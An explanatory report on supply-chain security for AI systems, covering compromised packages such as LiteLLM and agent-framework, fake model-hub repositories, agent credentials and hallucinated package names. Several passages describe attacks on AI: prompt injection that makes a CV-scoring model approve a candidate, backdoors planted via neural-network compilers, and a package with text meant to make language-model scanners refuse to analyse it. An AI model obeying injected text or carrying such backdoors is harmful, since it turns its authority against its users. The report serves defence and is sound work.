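# Supply-chain trust in AI systems: packages, pretrained models and agent permissions

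## What does an AI system trust when it uses someone else's component?

Supply-chain trust in software means relying on parts that others made when building or running a program. A supply-chain attack harms its victim through one of those parts. In 2020, for example, intruders put malicious code into updates of Orion, a network management product from SolarWinds, and gained access to US government agencies and other organisations that had installed the official updates. AI systems share this exposure with all modern software. They also add parts that older programs did not have, such as trained models and programs that act on a model's output with little human supervision.

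### The parts of an AI system

The example from here on is an imaginary company that sells kitchenware online and employs two developers. It wants a program that answers customers' emails, looks up their orders and pays refunds when complaints are justified.

The developers start with code. A package is a bundle of reusable code that a developer installs by name, and a registry is a public service that stores and distributes packages. PyPI is the registry for the programming language Python, and npm is the one for JavaScript. The developers install an agent framework from PyPI, which is a package that handles the routine work of connecting a language model to other software. The framework needs other packages to run, and those packages need others in turn. The installer fetches all of these packages, called dependencies, automatically, so the developers may be running code written by dozens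 of people they could not list.

Next the company needs a model. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The company chooses an open-weight model, one whose publisher lets anyone download the weights and run them on their own machines. It finds the model on a model hub, a site that distributes pretrained models. In *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) studied Hugging Face, the largest such hub. They treat a model as a package that has weights, an architecture, a training dataset and performance figures in addition to the usual code, documentation and licence. The documentation page is called a model card.

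The framework and the model together make an agent. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system that uses a language model to take in information, keep track of earlier steps, plan, and change its surroundings by calling tools or contacting other agents. A tool is a function or service that the agent can call, such as a web browser or a file system. The company connects its mailbox, order database and payment service as tools. For each tool, the agent needs a credential, which is a secret such as a password or token that gives its holder access. Each credential carries certain permissions, for instance to read orders but not change them. The developers keep all three credentials in a configuration file next to the agent's code.

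Anyone can write to the mailbox, so the agent is also exposed to prompt injection, which is text in the material an agent reads that the agent follows as if its user had given the instruction. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs with a language model. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model may do so. A database can keep commands and data apart, but a language model receives both as a single run of text and predicts what comes next, with no internal boundary between them. David C doubts that anyone will completely fix this weakness, so any customer complaint the company's agent reads could contain text that it follows as a command.

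### Four questions about a component

Before they use any of these components, the developers could ask four questions about it. Who made it (origin)? Did anyone alter it on the way from its maker (integrity)? What does it do when it runs, including on inputs that nobody has tried (behaviour)? Which files, accounts and machines can it reach (authority)?

A component can arrive intact and still have a false origin. On 7 May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer, in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026), described a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a tool released the month before to detect and remove personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). The imitation's files were presumably intact, since people who downloaded them received what the uploader had published. Comparing checksums, short fingerprints computed from a file's contents, would have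 shown no discrepancy. But the uploader was not OpenAI, and one of the files fetched and ran a program that steals passwords and other secrets. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run it on a Windows machine to replace every credential accessible from that machine, including server login keys, cloud tokens and passwords stored in the browser, which gives a fair idea of the authority the file had.

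The Orion updates failed in another way. They did come from SolarWinds, so a customer who checked only their origin would have accepted them and had its network compromised.

### The evidence on which people decide

Checking a component's behaviour directly is difficult. Someone would have to read the code of every dependency, or test a model on inputs that no one has yet thought of. People therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as signs that are easy to check and often accompany a sound component.

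Developers usually judge a package by whether it has a familiar name and a high download count. Many also look at stars, which users of the code-hosting site GitHub give to projects they approve of. Outsiders can forge these figures. *How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics?* (2025) points to ready-made software for inflating download counts on npm. *SourceBroken* (2025), an analysis of the package-rating system SourceRank, describes an even easier method. The publisher of a package states which GitHub repository it belongs to, and a false link to a respected project is enough for SourceRank to count that project's stars and contributors toward the package's score.

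It is less certain whether fake popularity influences developers. Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, added stars to 100 of 622 new Python packages and found no detectable effect on downloads three months later. In a second experiment, they raised the median download count of a random set of packages from about 20 to about 100, and again found no effect. Observational data are consistent with this. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) matched repositories with fake-star campaigns to 738 packages, and about 70 per cent of those packages had no other open-source package depending on them. These results are mildly reassuring, but the experiments added only small numbers of stars and downloads to obscure packages, and Shen and Sood caution that larger numbers might work. They add that a single organisation adopting a malicious package could matter a great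 deal and would not show up in their data.

Developers also have no agreed way to weigh the signs against each other. *DCI* (2026) proposes a single score built from nine factors, including security, documentation and reputation, with weights taken from a survey of ten developers. *DCI* presents the score as a way to organise evidence for further investigation, not as a guarantee that a package is safe.

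People choosing a model look at its publisher and its scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests. The 12 practitioners whom Jiang and colleagues interviewed commonly chose models from large technology companies, and most took popularity as a sign of the community's trust. Nine complained that a model's actual performance often differs from what is claimed. Only three raised security or privacy risks. The hub let organisations prove their identity, but only 199 of 6,243 had done so in 2022, and that share may well have changed since.

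More recent interviews suggest that researchers rely more on recommendations than on measurements when choosing models. *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) reports interviews with eight computer science researchers, seven of whom chose models mainly on the advice of peers. Those who knew of public model rankings distrusted them but still used them as a rough guide. The sample is small and consists of people connected to one Canadian university. A benchmark score is evidence of ability on the tasks tested, but it gives little evidence about whether a model contains a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that someone has planted and that appears only on certain inputs.

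Popularity is no more reliable a sign of trustworthiness on a model hub than on a package registry. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) notes that automated systems that repeatedly fetch the same model can inflate its download count without anyone intending to deceive. *Learning From the Best* (2026) compared 66,909 Hugging Face models and found that the popular ones have longer model cards, more code examples and more links to code and papers. An impostor can copy all of these. Whoever uploaded the fake Privacy Filter copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, and the repository was among the hub's top trending entries, with more than 200,000 downloads in a day, a figure that HiddenLayer thinks was probably inflated.

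An agent's access rests on even weaker evidence. The mailbox provider shows one of the developers a consent screen that names the application and lists the permissions it requests, such as reading and sending mail. Once the developer approves, the agent holds a credential that works until it expires or someone revokes it. The screen gives no information about the strangers whose emails the agent will read. Yet in David C's view, the company should plan for the worst that any of them could do with direct access to the agent's tools, because an outsider can confuse the agent into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. The screen also lists permissions one by one, but Chu points out that harm can arise from a combination of actions that are each authorised.

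Companies thus accept packages, models and agents mostly on evidence of their origin or popularity, but nobody uses that evidence to decide how much authority they get. Python gives the framework's code the same rights as the program that loads it, so all of the framework's dependencies can read the configuration file with the company's three credentials. Some packages run code even while they are being installed. The model's output determines which refunds the agent requests. Companies also tend to decide only once whether to accept a component, then keep it for months. In *Agents of Chaos*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents and describe a recurring gap between when malicious content enters a system and when it takes effect, often in a different component.

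### Why reading the source is not enough

Thompson (1984) explained in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, why reading code before running it is not enough to establish that it is safe. He discussed the compiler, the tool that translates human-readable source code into the binary form that a machine executes. His argument has three steps.

The first step is that a program can contain a description of itself and print an exact copy of its own source, along with any extra material its author has added.

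The second concerns compilers written in the language they compile. Such a compiler can contain information that its source lacks. Suppose that the C compiler has no symbol for the vertical tab, a control character with code 11. The programmer defines the symbol as 11 in the compiler's source, compiles it and installs the result. The programmer can then replace the 11 in the source with the symbol itself, because the installed binary already contains the number.

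In the third step, Thompson altered the compiler so that it added a password he knew whenever it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second alteration that recognised when the compiler was compiling its own source and inserted both alterations. After compiling and installing this version once, he could delete both alterations from the source. The installed compiler would still turn the clean source into a corrupt compiler, which in turn produced a corrupt login program. Thompson concluded that examining source code, however closely, does not make an untrusted program safe to use, and suggested that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote it.

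According to *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), Thompson later gave assurances that his corrupt compiler never left Bell Labs. His argument also applies to tools other than compilers. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) demonstrates the same chain of infection with strip, a utility that processes programs after compilation.

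*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010) offers a partial answer. A reviewer compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the output with the suspect binary. If the two match bit for bit, the source accurately represents the binary, and reading the source is worthwhile again. This assumes that the second compiler does not carry the same corruption. *Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers* (2025) considers this method and several others, and concludes that each helps but none removes the problem entirely.

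Inspection can still be useful. Thompson conceded that even a casual reader would have become suspicious of his first alteration. The malicious file in the fake Privacy Filter was a Python script that users could have opened before running it.

### What carries over to model weights

Thompson's main point also applies to models. A model's closest equivalent to source code is its training program and training data, and reading those does not establish what the finished weights do. Build tools can also compromise a model. *ImpNet* (2022) describes a backdoor that enters when a compiler converts a neural network into a form that a device can run, so inspecting the original network would miss it.

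The bit-for-bit test works much less well for models, because it depends on a published source and a build that gives the same result every time. Publishers of models often omit training logs and details of their data, and two practitioners in Jiang and colleagues' study had followed the published steps, down to the hardware, without reaching the claimed results, let alone identical weights. Even a perfect match would establish less than it does for a compiler. It would show that the weights came from a certain program and dataset, but nobody can work out from a large dataset how the model will answer a particular email. McDanel (2025) also argues in *Beyond Trusting Trust* that weights combine in ways that make them much harder to examine for malicious behaviour than a compiler's binary.

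For models that write code, McDanel proposes comparing the output of several independent models and treating discrepancies as a warning. This makes a hidden exploit less likely but does not rule one out, and it would presumably do little against a flaw that all the models share. Code-writing models do have one advantage over Thompson's compiler, because their output is source code that a person can read.

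Another difference is that Thompson's compiler corrupted its successor, because programmers used it to build the successor. The kitchenware company only runs its model and does not use it to build another. Developers do train new models from old ones, but experiments are needed to find out whether planted behaviour survives that process, because Thompson's argument does not establish it.

Model weights have no access to anything by themselves. The model turns a customer's email into more text, and the surrounding program determines whether that text can trigger a payment. Although the company's developers cannot interpret the model's weights, they can still require a colleague's approval for refunds above a set amount.

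## How does malicious code arrive in packages that developers already trust?

The kitchenware company's developers chose their agent framework once, but they install it again whenever they set up a new machine or rebuild their program. Each time, the installer may fetch newer code than they tried out. Someone who publishes a malicious release under an established package's name can therefore reach its users without persuading them to do anything new. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), which describes two such attacks, notes that most malware on the registry arrives in new packages whose creators hope somebody will install them.

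### What happens during an installation

A package lists its dependencies by name, usually with a range of acceptable versions, such as "1.80 or later". The installer looks for a set of versions that satisfies every package's list, normally taking the newest when several would do. Ranges let bug fixes reach users without every author having to edit a list. They also mean that installing the same program twice, an hour apart, can produce different code, and the only visible sign may be a changed version number among many lines of output.

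Developers can prevent this by pinning a package, which means specifying one exact version. Pinning only the framework is not enough if it allows a range of versions of another package. A lock file pins the whole set of dependencies and records a checksum for each file, so the installer rejects any file whose contents have changed.

New code can also run during installation, before anyone uses the package. An npm package may include install scripts, which are commands the installer runs before or after it unpacks the package. Honest authors use them to prepare a package for the user's machine, for example by compiling part of it. A malicious script runs with the same permissions as the person or system installing the package.

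Python packages come as source distributions or wheels. A source distribution can run code while the installer builds it. A wheel is a ready-built archive that does not run code on installation, but it can place a .pth startup file among the installed packages. Python reads these files every time it starts and executes any line that begins with an import command. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) describes a credential stealer that used such a file. It ran whenever Python started in that environment, even if no program loaded the package it came with.

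### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

In March 2026 attackers used one trusted tool to reach another. They began with Trivy, an open-source scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run Trivy in their build pipelines, the automated systems that turn source code into published releases. Projects on GitHub can add it as a GitHub Action, a ready-made pipeline step.

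Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) traces the intrusion to late February, when attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's pipeline and took a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials but missed some, so the attackers kept their access. On 19 March they published a malicious release, Trivy 0.69.4.

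The attackers also changed the GitHub Action without releasing a new version. Projects usually refer to an Action by a tag, a label that looks like a version number and points to a particular state of the code. Anyone with enough control over the repository can move a tag. The attackers moved 76 of the Action's 77 tags to malicious code and copied the author names, dates and descriptions of the original changes so that the history looked ordinary. The altered Action collected credentials before running the real scan, so users still saw the report they expected. According to GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), the malicious release was available for about three hours and the altered Action for about twelve.

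One of the projects that ran Trivy was LiteLLM, a Python package that gives programs a common way to call language models from different providers. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explain how the theft probably happened. All steps of their pipeline shared one environment on CircleCI, a commercial build service, and that environment contained long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI. The pipeline did not pin Trivy, so a compromised copy of the scanner had access to credentials it did not need, and the attackers took them.

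This explanation involves the Trivy program, not the GitHub Action. OSV's *Malicious code in litellm (PyPI)* (2026), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, instead attributes the theft to a scan in a GitHub workflow. The maintainers are better placed to know which build service they used, but they describe their account as their current understanding.

On 24 March, at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, and soon afterwards 1.82.8. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes malicious code in a server module in both versions, and also in a startup file in 1.82.8. The code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, server login keys and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. The attackers had bypassed the official pipeline, so a developer who read the source code on GitHub before upgrading would have found nothing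 wrong. Users of LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, were safe because the image pins its dependencies. Other people were exposed without choosing LiteLLM, because an agent framework or another package they used required it.

LiteLLM says the two releases were online for about 40 minutes, but PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes passed between their upload and their quarantine, when the registry blocks downloads of a suspect package while it investigates. PyPI's figure is more credible because it comes from the registry itself, which received the first user report 79 minutes after the upload. If LiteLLM's figure were right, the releases would already have been gone by then.

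The download counts differ for the same reason. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) reports Daniel Hnyk's count of 46,996, which covers only 46 minutes.

PyPI's count works out at roughly 780 downloads a minute, against a normal rate for LiteLLM of about 1,700. PyPI concludes from this that 40 to 50 per cent of installations were taking the latest release, leaving the choice of version to the installer. Hnyk found that 88 per cent of the 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM did not restrict the version in a way that would have kept the malicious releases out.

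Download counts can overstate the number of victims, because automated systems may download a package many times a day and some of the machines that installed LiteLLM will have held nothing worth stealing. The best-documented harm is the spread from one project to the next. PyPI attributes the malicious releases of both LiteLLM and Telnyx, a telephony package, to credentials exposed through Trivy. It is much less certain how many organisations then lost credentials through LiteLLM. FutureSearch, which first reported the malware to PyPI, states in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that none of its own users were harmed. Datadog Security Labs nevertheless advise anyone who installed either malicious version to assume that every credential on the machine has leaked. This is sensible because an owner can rarely prove that a particular key stayed private.

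The malware in Trivy contains a comment naming a group called TeamPCP. Aqua Security considers the attribution plausible because the code resembles the group's earlier tools, but it warns that someone else could have planted the name.

### Why AI keys are worth stealing

LiteLLM is also used as a gateway, a server that receives requests from a company's programs and forwards each one to the chosen language model provider with the right key. The company can then switch models and track its spending in one place. This setup also puts the keys for all of its providers in one process, often together with database and cloud credentials.

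Thieves can turn these keys into money quickly, because providers charge for use and bill the key's owner. A reseller loads stolen keys onto a proxy server and sells access to it. Customers send their prompts to the proxy, which forwards them under one of the keys and switches to another when the first stops working. The customers get cheap use of expensive models, and the provider sees only the victim's account. In a lawsuit that became public in January 2025, Microsoft accused a group of running such a business. It alleged that the group collected exposed customer credentials, used them to access Microsoft's AI services, and resold the access with instructions for producing content the services prohibit.

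Malware authors now target AI keys. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026) describes npm malware from February 2026 that searched for API keys for nine model providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. Unless the kitchenware company had set a spending limit, it would notice such a theft only when the bill arrived.

### Microsoft's agent-framework

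In November 2026 attackers compromised agent-framework, a PyPI package that the company could well have been using. It installs Microsoft Agent Framework, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents. According to Read, the first malicious version, 1.26.1, was published at 20:35 UTC on 17 November and the second, 1.26.2, at 21:08. PyPI had removed both by about 21:30. Each version still installed Microsoft's genuine core package, so the framework worked normally while a credential stealer ran in the background.

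The stealer copied stored secrets, including Azure credentials and Hugging Face access tokens, and also tried to obtain new ones. A program running on an Azure machine can get a temporary token without a password by asking a local service. The program can then use the token, which represents the machine, to open a database or a store of secrets. Build pipelines can similarly exchange a signed statement of their identity for access to a cloud account. Security teams generally recommend these arrangements because they leave no permanent password to steal, but malicious code already running on the machine can make the same requests as the legitimate program. Version 1.26.1 requested tokens for 12 Azure services and for Microsoft's build system, Azure DevOps. Version 1.26.2 also requested identity tokens from GitHub's build system.

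Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) cites the security company StepSecurity, which cautions that the code only attempts these requests and that nobody has confirmed that a service issued a token. StepSecurity also warns that replacing stored passwords does not cancel tokens that a service has already issued. A victim therefore has to review what each machine and pipeline is allowed to request, which takes longer than changing passwords.

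The damage was probably small. In *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*, Fadilpašić (2026) reports that the attackers pushed the two versions within roughly half an hour, and both were gone less than an hour after the first upload. The attackers also limited how much they could collect by sending the stolen data to a free web service that stores at most 100 messages per address. Read confirmed that it captured no more than 50. Several of those may have come from one machine, since the stealer ran each time Python started, but a single message could contain working credentials for a whole cloud account.

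It is not clear how the attackers obtained the right to publish. Read found no matching release in Microsoft's GitHub repository, and the malicious version lacked the source archive that normally accompanies a release, so someone may have uploaded it directly to PyPI. The attackers could still publish after the registry had quarantined their first version. In May, attackers had used a stolen PyPI token to compromise another Microsoft package, durabletask, but Read has not linked the two incidents. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) notes in its report on the May attack that an illegitimate release can come from a legitimate publisher's account.

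### How package worms spread

In the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks, people decided where to use the stolen credentials. A worm automates that step. It runs on a developer's machine or in a build pipeline and finds a token for publishing packages. It then looks up the packages the token's owner maintains, adds a copy of itself to each, and publishes them as new versions. When another maintainer installs one of those versions, the process starts again. A package with few users can therefore spread the worm widely if some of those users maintain popular packages.

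Several worms of this kind spread on npm in 2026. iTnews' *"CanisterWorm" supply chain malware attacks npm* reports that one of them reached nearly 50 packages in March, after an attacker stole a publisher's credentials. The security company Aikido attributed it to the group behind the Trivy attack, but another company, Socket, did not firmly attribute it. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) describes a wave in May that compromised packages from the web project TanStack and from two AI companies. In the Mistral AI packages, the attackers added an install script that downloaded and ran the malware.

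The attack on Tensorlake in October followed the same pattern. Tensorlake is a cloud service that runs AI agents and AI-generated code in isolated environments, and developers connect to it through an npm package. The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) puts the first malicious change to the project's public repository at 01:20 UTC on 7 October, under a maintainer's name. About a day later, the project's own release process published the altered code as version 0.5.144. An install script started the worm, which searched for npm and GitHub tokens, cloud credentials, cryptocurrency wallets and the configuration files of AI coding assistants, and could republish the victim's packages.

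The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) that Tensorlake's isolation offered no protection here. The isolation confines code that customers run in the service, but customers install the package on their own machines, where their credentials are.

The worm also made it risky to revoke a stolen GitHub token, which is a normal response to theft. It kept checking whether the token still worked, and if the owner had revoked it, the worm could run commands supplied by the attacker. Mishcon de Reya describes these commands as designed to wipe the victim's home directory, so victims would do better to disconnect the machine before revoking anything.

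The Tensorlake and LiteLLM attacks call for different defences. After the March attacks, LiteLLM began moving to Trusted Publishers, a PyPI feature that replaces a permanent publishing token with a short-lived one that the registry issues to a recognised build pipeline. This would have made the credentials in LiteLLM's pipeline much less useful to a thief. It does little against an attacker who can change the source code and let the official pipeline publish it, as happened at Tensorlake. To guard against that, PyPI recommends a GitHub setting that holds each release until a person approves it. The approver would still have to look at the changes, which at Tensorlake had been in the public repository for a day.

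### How defenders find malicious releases

Early detection limits the damage. Mishcon de Reya reports that researchers detected the Tensorlake release about 11 minutes after publication. At its average of about 12,000 downloads a week, the package would have been downloaded around 13 times in that period. LiteLLM's malicious versions had thousands of times as many downloads.

A language model can help check new releases for malicious code. In *How we caught the Axios supply chain attack* (2026), Joe Desimone of the security company Elastic describes a monitor he built in an afternoon. The program watches npm and PyPI for new releases of the 15,000 most downloaded packages. It downloads the old and new versions without installing them, lists the differences, and asks a language model whether the changes look malicious. Desimone used the compromised Telnyx release to tune his instructions to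 the model.

Three days later the monitor raised an alert about Axios, one of the most widely used packages on npm. Attackers had taken over a maintainer's account and published two versions of the package. These versions contained almost no suspicious code themselves, but they added a new dependency whose install script delivered the malware. Elastic's security software had already raised an alert on a machine that had installed the package, but Desimone's colleagues did not know how the malware had arrived until he told them what his monitor had found.

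This result is impressive for so little work, but it is weak evidence of how well the method performs. Desimone saw no false alarms over a few days, but he concedes that the sample was small and that he may have fitted his instructions too closely to one example. Nobody counted the malicious releases that the monitor missed. The list of 15,000 packages also leaves out less popular ones, which a worm can use just as well. Attackers have begun to respond, too. OSV's *Malicious code in pyphetools (PyPI)* (2026) reports that a package in a related campaign included text meant to make language-model scanners refuse to analyse it.

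Once someone finds a malicious release, the registry has to act. PyPI quarantined LiteLLM 72 minutes after the first of 13 reports about it. For Telnyx, PyPI used a newer system that gives more weight to reports from trusted researchers and can quarantine a package automatically, but the quarantine still came 117 minutes after the first report. PyPI does not explain the difference, and two incidents are too few to show much about the new system. PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, too many for its staff to review by hand.

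GitHub, which owns npm, revoked the registry's older, non-expiring publishing tokens in December 2025, but the worms of 2026 show that attackers still found publishing rights to steal. Install scripts also remained a problem; the one in the Tensorlake package ran automatically in October 2026. Developers can avoid some of this by using pnpm instead of npm's own installer. Since January 2025, pnpm has blocked dependencies' install scripts unless the developer allows them.

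### What a delay would have avoided

If most malicious releases disappear within hours, a developer can avoid them by refusing to install anything very new. PyPI recommends this and gives a three-day delay as an example. When it published this advice in April 2026, the installer uv already supported such a rule, and PyPI expected the next version of pip, the standard installer, to accept a delay in days. The rule applies to every package the installer considers, so it also covers dependencies the developer has never heard of.

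How long each release stayed online shows what a delay in installing it would have achieved. The table assumes that the installer measures a release's age from its publication.

| Attack | Time online | One-day delay | Seven-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4, March 2026 | about 3 hours | avoided | avoided |
| Trivy's GitHub Action, March 2026 | about 12 hours | not avoided, because the attackers moved existing tags | not avoided |
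| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | avoided | avoided |
| Telnyx, March 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes | avoided | avoided |
| durabletask, May 2026 | a few hours | avoided | avoided |
| Tensorlake, October 2026 | removed on the day of release | avoided | avoided |
| agent-framework, November 2026 | less than an hour | avoided | avoided |
| XZ Utils, February 2024 | about five weeks | not avoided | not avoided |

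A one-day delay would have stopped all of the malicious new releases from 2026 in the table, so a seven-day delay would have stopped no more. This strongly supports a short delay, but it is weaker evidence that a longer one is pointless, because a list of attacks discovered within hours favours short waits. Attackers can also delay their malware's activity. Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the February 2026 worm delayed its second stage for 48 to 96 hours on developers' machines. Its first stage stole some secrets immediately, so a careful reader of the code could have caught it on the first day, but a user watching only for odd behaviour might not have noticed it until the fifth.

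The altered Trivy Action requires a different remedy because the attackers changed what old version tags pointed to, so a project could run malicious code without upgrading anything. A rule based on the dates of code changes would also have failed, because the attackers copied the old dates. Aqua Security recommends referring to an Action by the fingerprint of its exact code instead of by a tag, because nobody can move a fingerprint to different code.

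The backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems include, shows how a patient attacker can defeat any practical delay in installing new versions. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project for more than two years and gained the right to publish releases. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor that could give an outsider control of servers through their remote login service. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it about five weeks later while investigating why logins had become slightly slower. A company that waited seven days before installing new versions would still have been exposed for about four weeks.

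Delays also create a risk when the new release is a security fix, because attackers can study the fix and exploit the weakness while users wait. PyPI therefore advises developers to combine a delay with a scanner that looks for known vulnerabilities. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that update dependencies automatically, exempt security updates from the delay by default. With this exemption, some new releases still arrive at once, and teams have to trust whoever classified them as security fixes.

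A more difficult objection to waiting before installing a release is that somebody has to install it first. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* (2026) explains that people noticed the LiteLLM malware because its author's mistake made it start copies of itself until the machine crashed. If every user had waited three days, those crashes would have come three days later, when everyone began to install the release.

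The other incidents make this less worrying. Desimone's monitor scanned the Axios release without installing it, and three security companies caught the malicious versions of agent-framework within an hour. Such scanners don't need ordinary users to run the code first, and a delay gives them time to work. But they check some packages more closely than others, and in the LiteLLM case the first report came from a user. The objection is strongest for obscure packages, where a few days may pass with no victims but also with nobody checking the code. A company with two developers cannot inspect those packages itself, so it would be relying on a delay without knowing whether anyone was checking them in the meantime.

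## How do AI coding assistants change which packages get installed?

LiteLLM's users had chosen a sound package and then received a bad release of it, but developers who use a coding assistant may not choose the package at all. A coding assistant uses a language model to write code on request, and its answers often include commands to install the packages the code needs. If a developer at the kitchenware company asks for a script that turns order confirmations into PDF files, the answer may name a package the developer has never heard of.

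AI coding assistants sometimes suggest plausible names for packages that do not exist. Trying to install one normally produces an error, but anyone with an email address can register an unused name on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first uploads. Slopsquatting means registering a nonexistent package name that language models generate, so that people or agents who follow the suggestion install the attacker's code. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) traces the term to April 2025, when Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation combined "AI slop" with "typosquatting".

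Typosquatting is an older attack in which an attacker registers a name one or two characters away from that of a popular package and waits for someone to mistype it. In dependency confusion, the attacker publishes a package on a public registry under a name that a company uses internally, and the company's installer may fetch it instead of the internal package. In slopsquatting, the wrong name comes from a model's answer, so a developer who copies it carefully still installs the wrong package.

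### How often models invent package names

Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement of how often AI models name packages that do not exist, in *We Have a Package for You!* (USENIX Security, 2025). They collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models released between mid-2023 and mid-2024. On average, 5.2 per cent of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7 per cent for open-source models. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names.

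In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) ran the same kind of test on five newer models in April 2026, using the 39,969 questions that Spracklen and colleagues had published. About half the questions came from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest. Half of all the questions asked for Python code and half for JavaScript. The models gave 199,840 answers. In November 2026 Churilov checked the package names in the answers against the live registries, using two methods for each registry and repeating every check at least 12 hours later. A name counted as invented only if no package had it when the model wrote the answer. The count also leaves out import names known to belong to real packages, because programs sometimes import a package under a different name (they import Pillow as PIL, for example).

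| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Answers with an invented name | Python answers only | JavaScript answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 4.15% | 0.69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 5.11% | 0.60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 5.88% | 1.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 4.68% | 0.81% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 3.85% | 0.59% |

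The best model in this group does no better than the best in the 2024 study, GPT-4 Turbo, which invented 3.59 per cent of the packages it named. The improvement is in open-weight models, where DeepSeek V3.2 now falls within the range of the commercial models. GPT-5.4-mini ranks last by one measure and first by the other because it returned no usable code for almost a third of the questions, and an answer without code contains no package names.

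The errors are also concentrated on a few names. All five models invented the same 104 names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These make up less than 5 per cent of the 2,282 distinct invented names but 42 per cent of the times a model wrote an invented name. An attacker who registered one of the 104 could reach users of several companies' models at once. An attacker could not register all of them, because four belong to a reserved section of npm where only the web framework Ember can publish, and PyPI prohibits certain names. Churilov does not estimate how many of the 88 PyPI names are still available. Just over half of the 104 differ by one character from the name of an existing package, so slopsquatting and typosquatting overlap.

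Churilov suggests two reasons why different models make the same mistakes. The first is that tutorials often refer to a package by an informal name, and all the providers train on similar public text. The second is that models may extend a naming convention too far. For example, Ember programs import modules with names such as @ember/service. These look like separate npm packages but come with Ember's main package, and the models include them in install commands. No one has directly tested either explanation.

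How often models invent package names depends heavily on the questions. In Churilov's data, models invented 2.3 to 3.1 per cent of the packages in answers to Stack Overflow questions, but 4.8 to 5.4 per cent in answers to questions written by a model. Hillah and colleagues gave six models 189 tasks from a standard coding benchmark, and the rate was close to zero. Those tasks mostly call for well-known libraries. A developer will therefore see few invented names when asking for common things, and more when asking for something obscure.

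The 2026 figures warrant some caution. They come from one author, Churilov, whose three earlier versions used outdated package lists and counted some correct import names as errors. Correcting this lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Churilov wrote down the plan for the new checks before making them, but the only evidence of the date is Churilov's local records. The questions have been public since January 2025, so the models may have seen them in training, which would make the rates too low.

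A more important limitation is that the models answered from memory. Many assistants now work as agents, which can search a registry or try to install a package and read the error message. An agent that finds a package missing can look for another, so it would probably correct many of these mistakes. But if an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds, the agent gets no error, and malicious code may already have run during the installation.

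### From an invented name to an infected machine

If each answer from Claude Haiku 4.5 independently has a 2.34 per cent chance of containing an invented package name, a developer who makes 30 requests has about a 51 per cent chance (1 − 0.9766³⁰) of seeing at least one. At the model's separate rates for the two languages, the chance is 72 per cent for 30 Python requests and 19 per cent for 30 JavaScript requests.

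The chance of harm is far smaller, because an attacker also has to register that name and put malware in the package, and the developer has to install it before the registry removes it. Churilov found that somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, about 1.1 per cent, within about six months. If each affected answer has only one invented name, the 30 answers contain 0.7 on average. Multiplying this by 1.1 per cent gives a chance of about 0.8 per cent that the developer has received a name somebody registers in that period.

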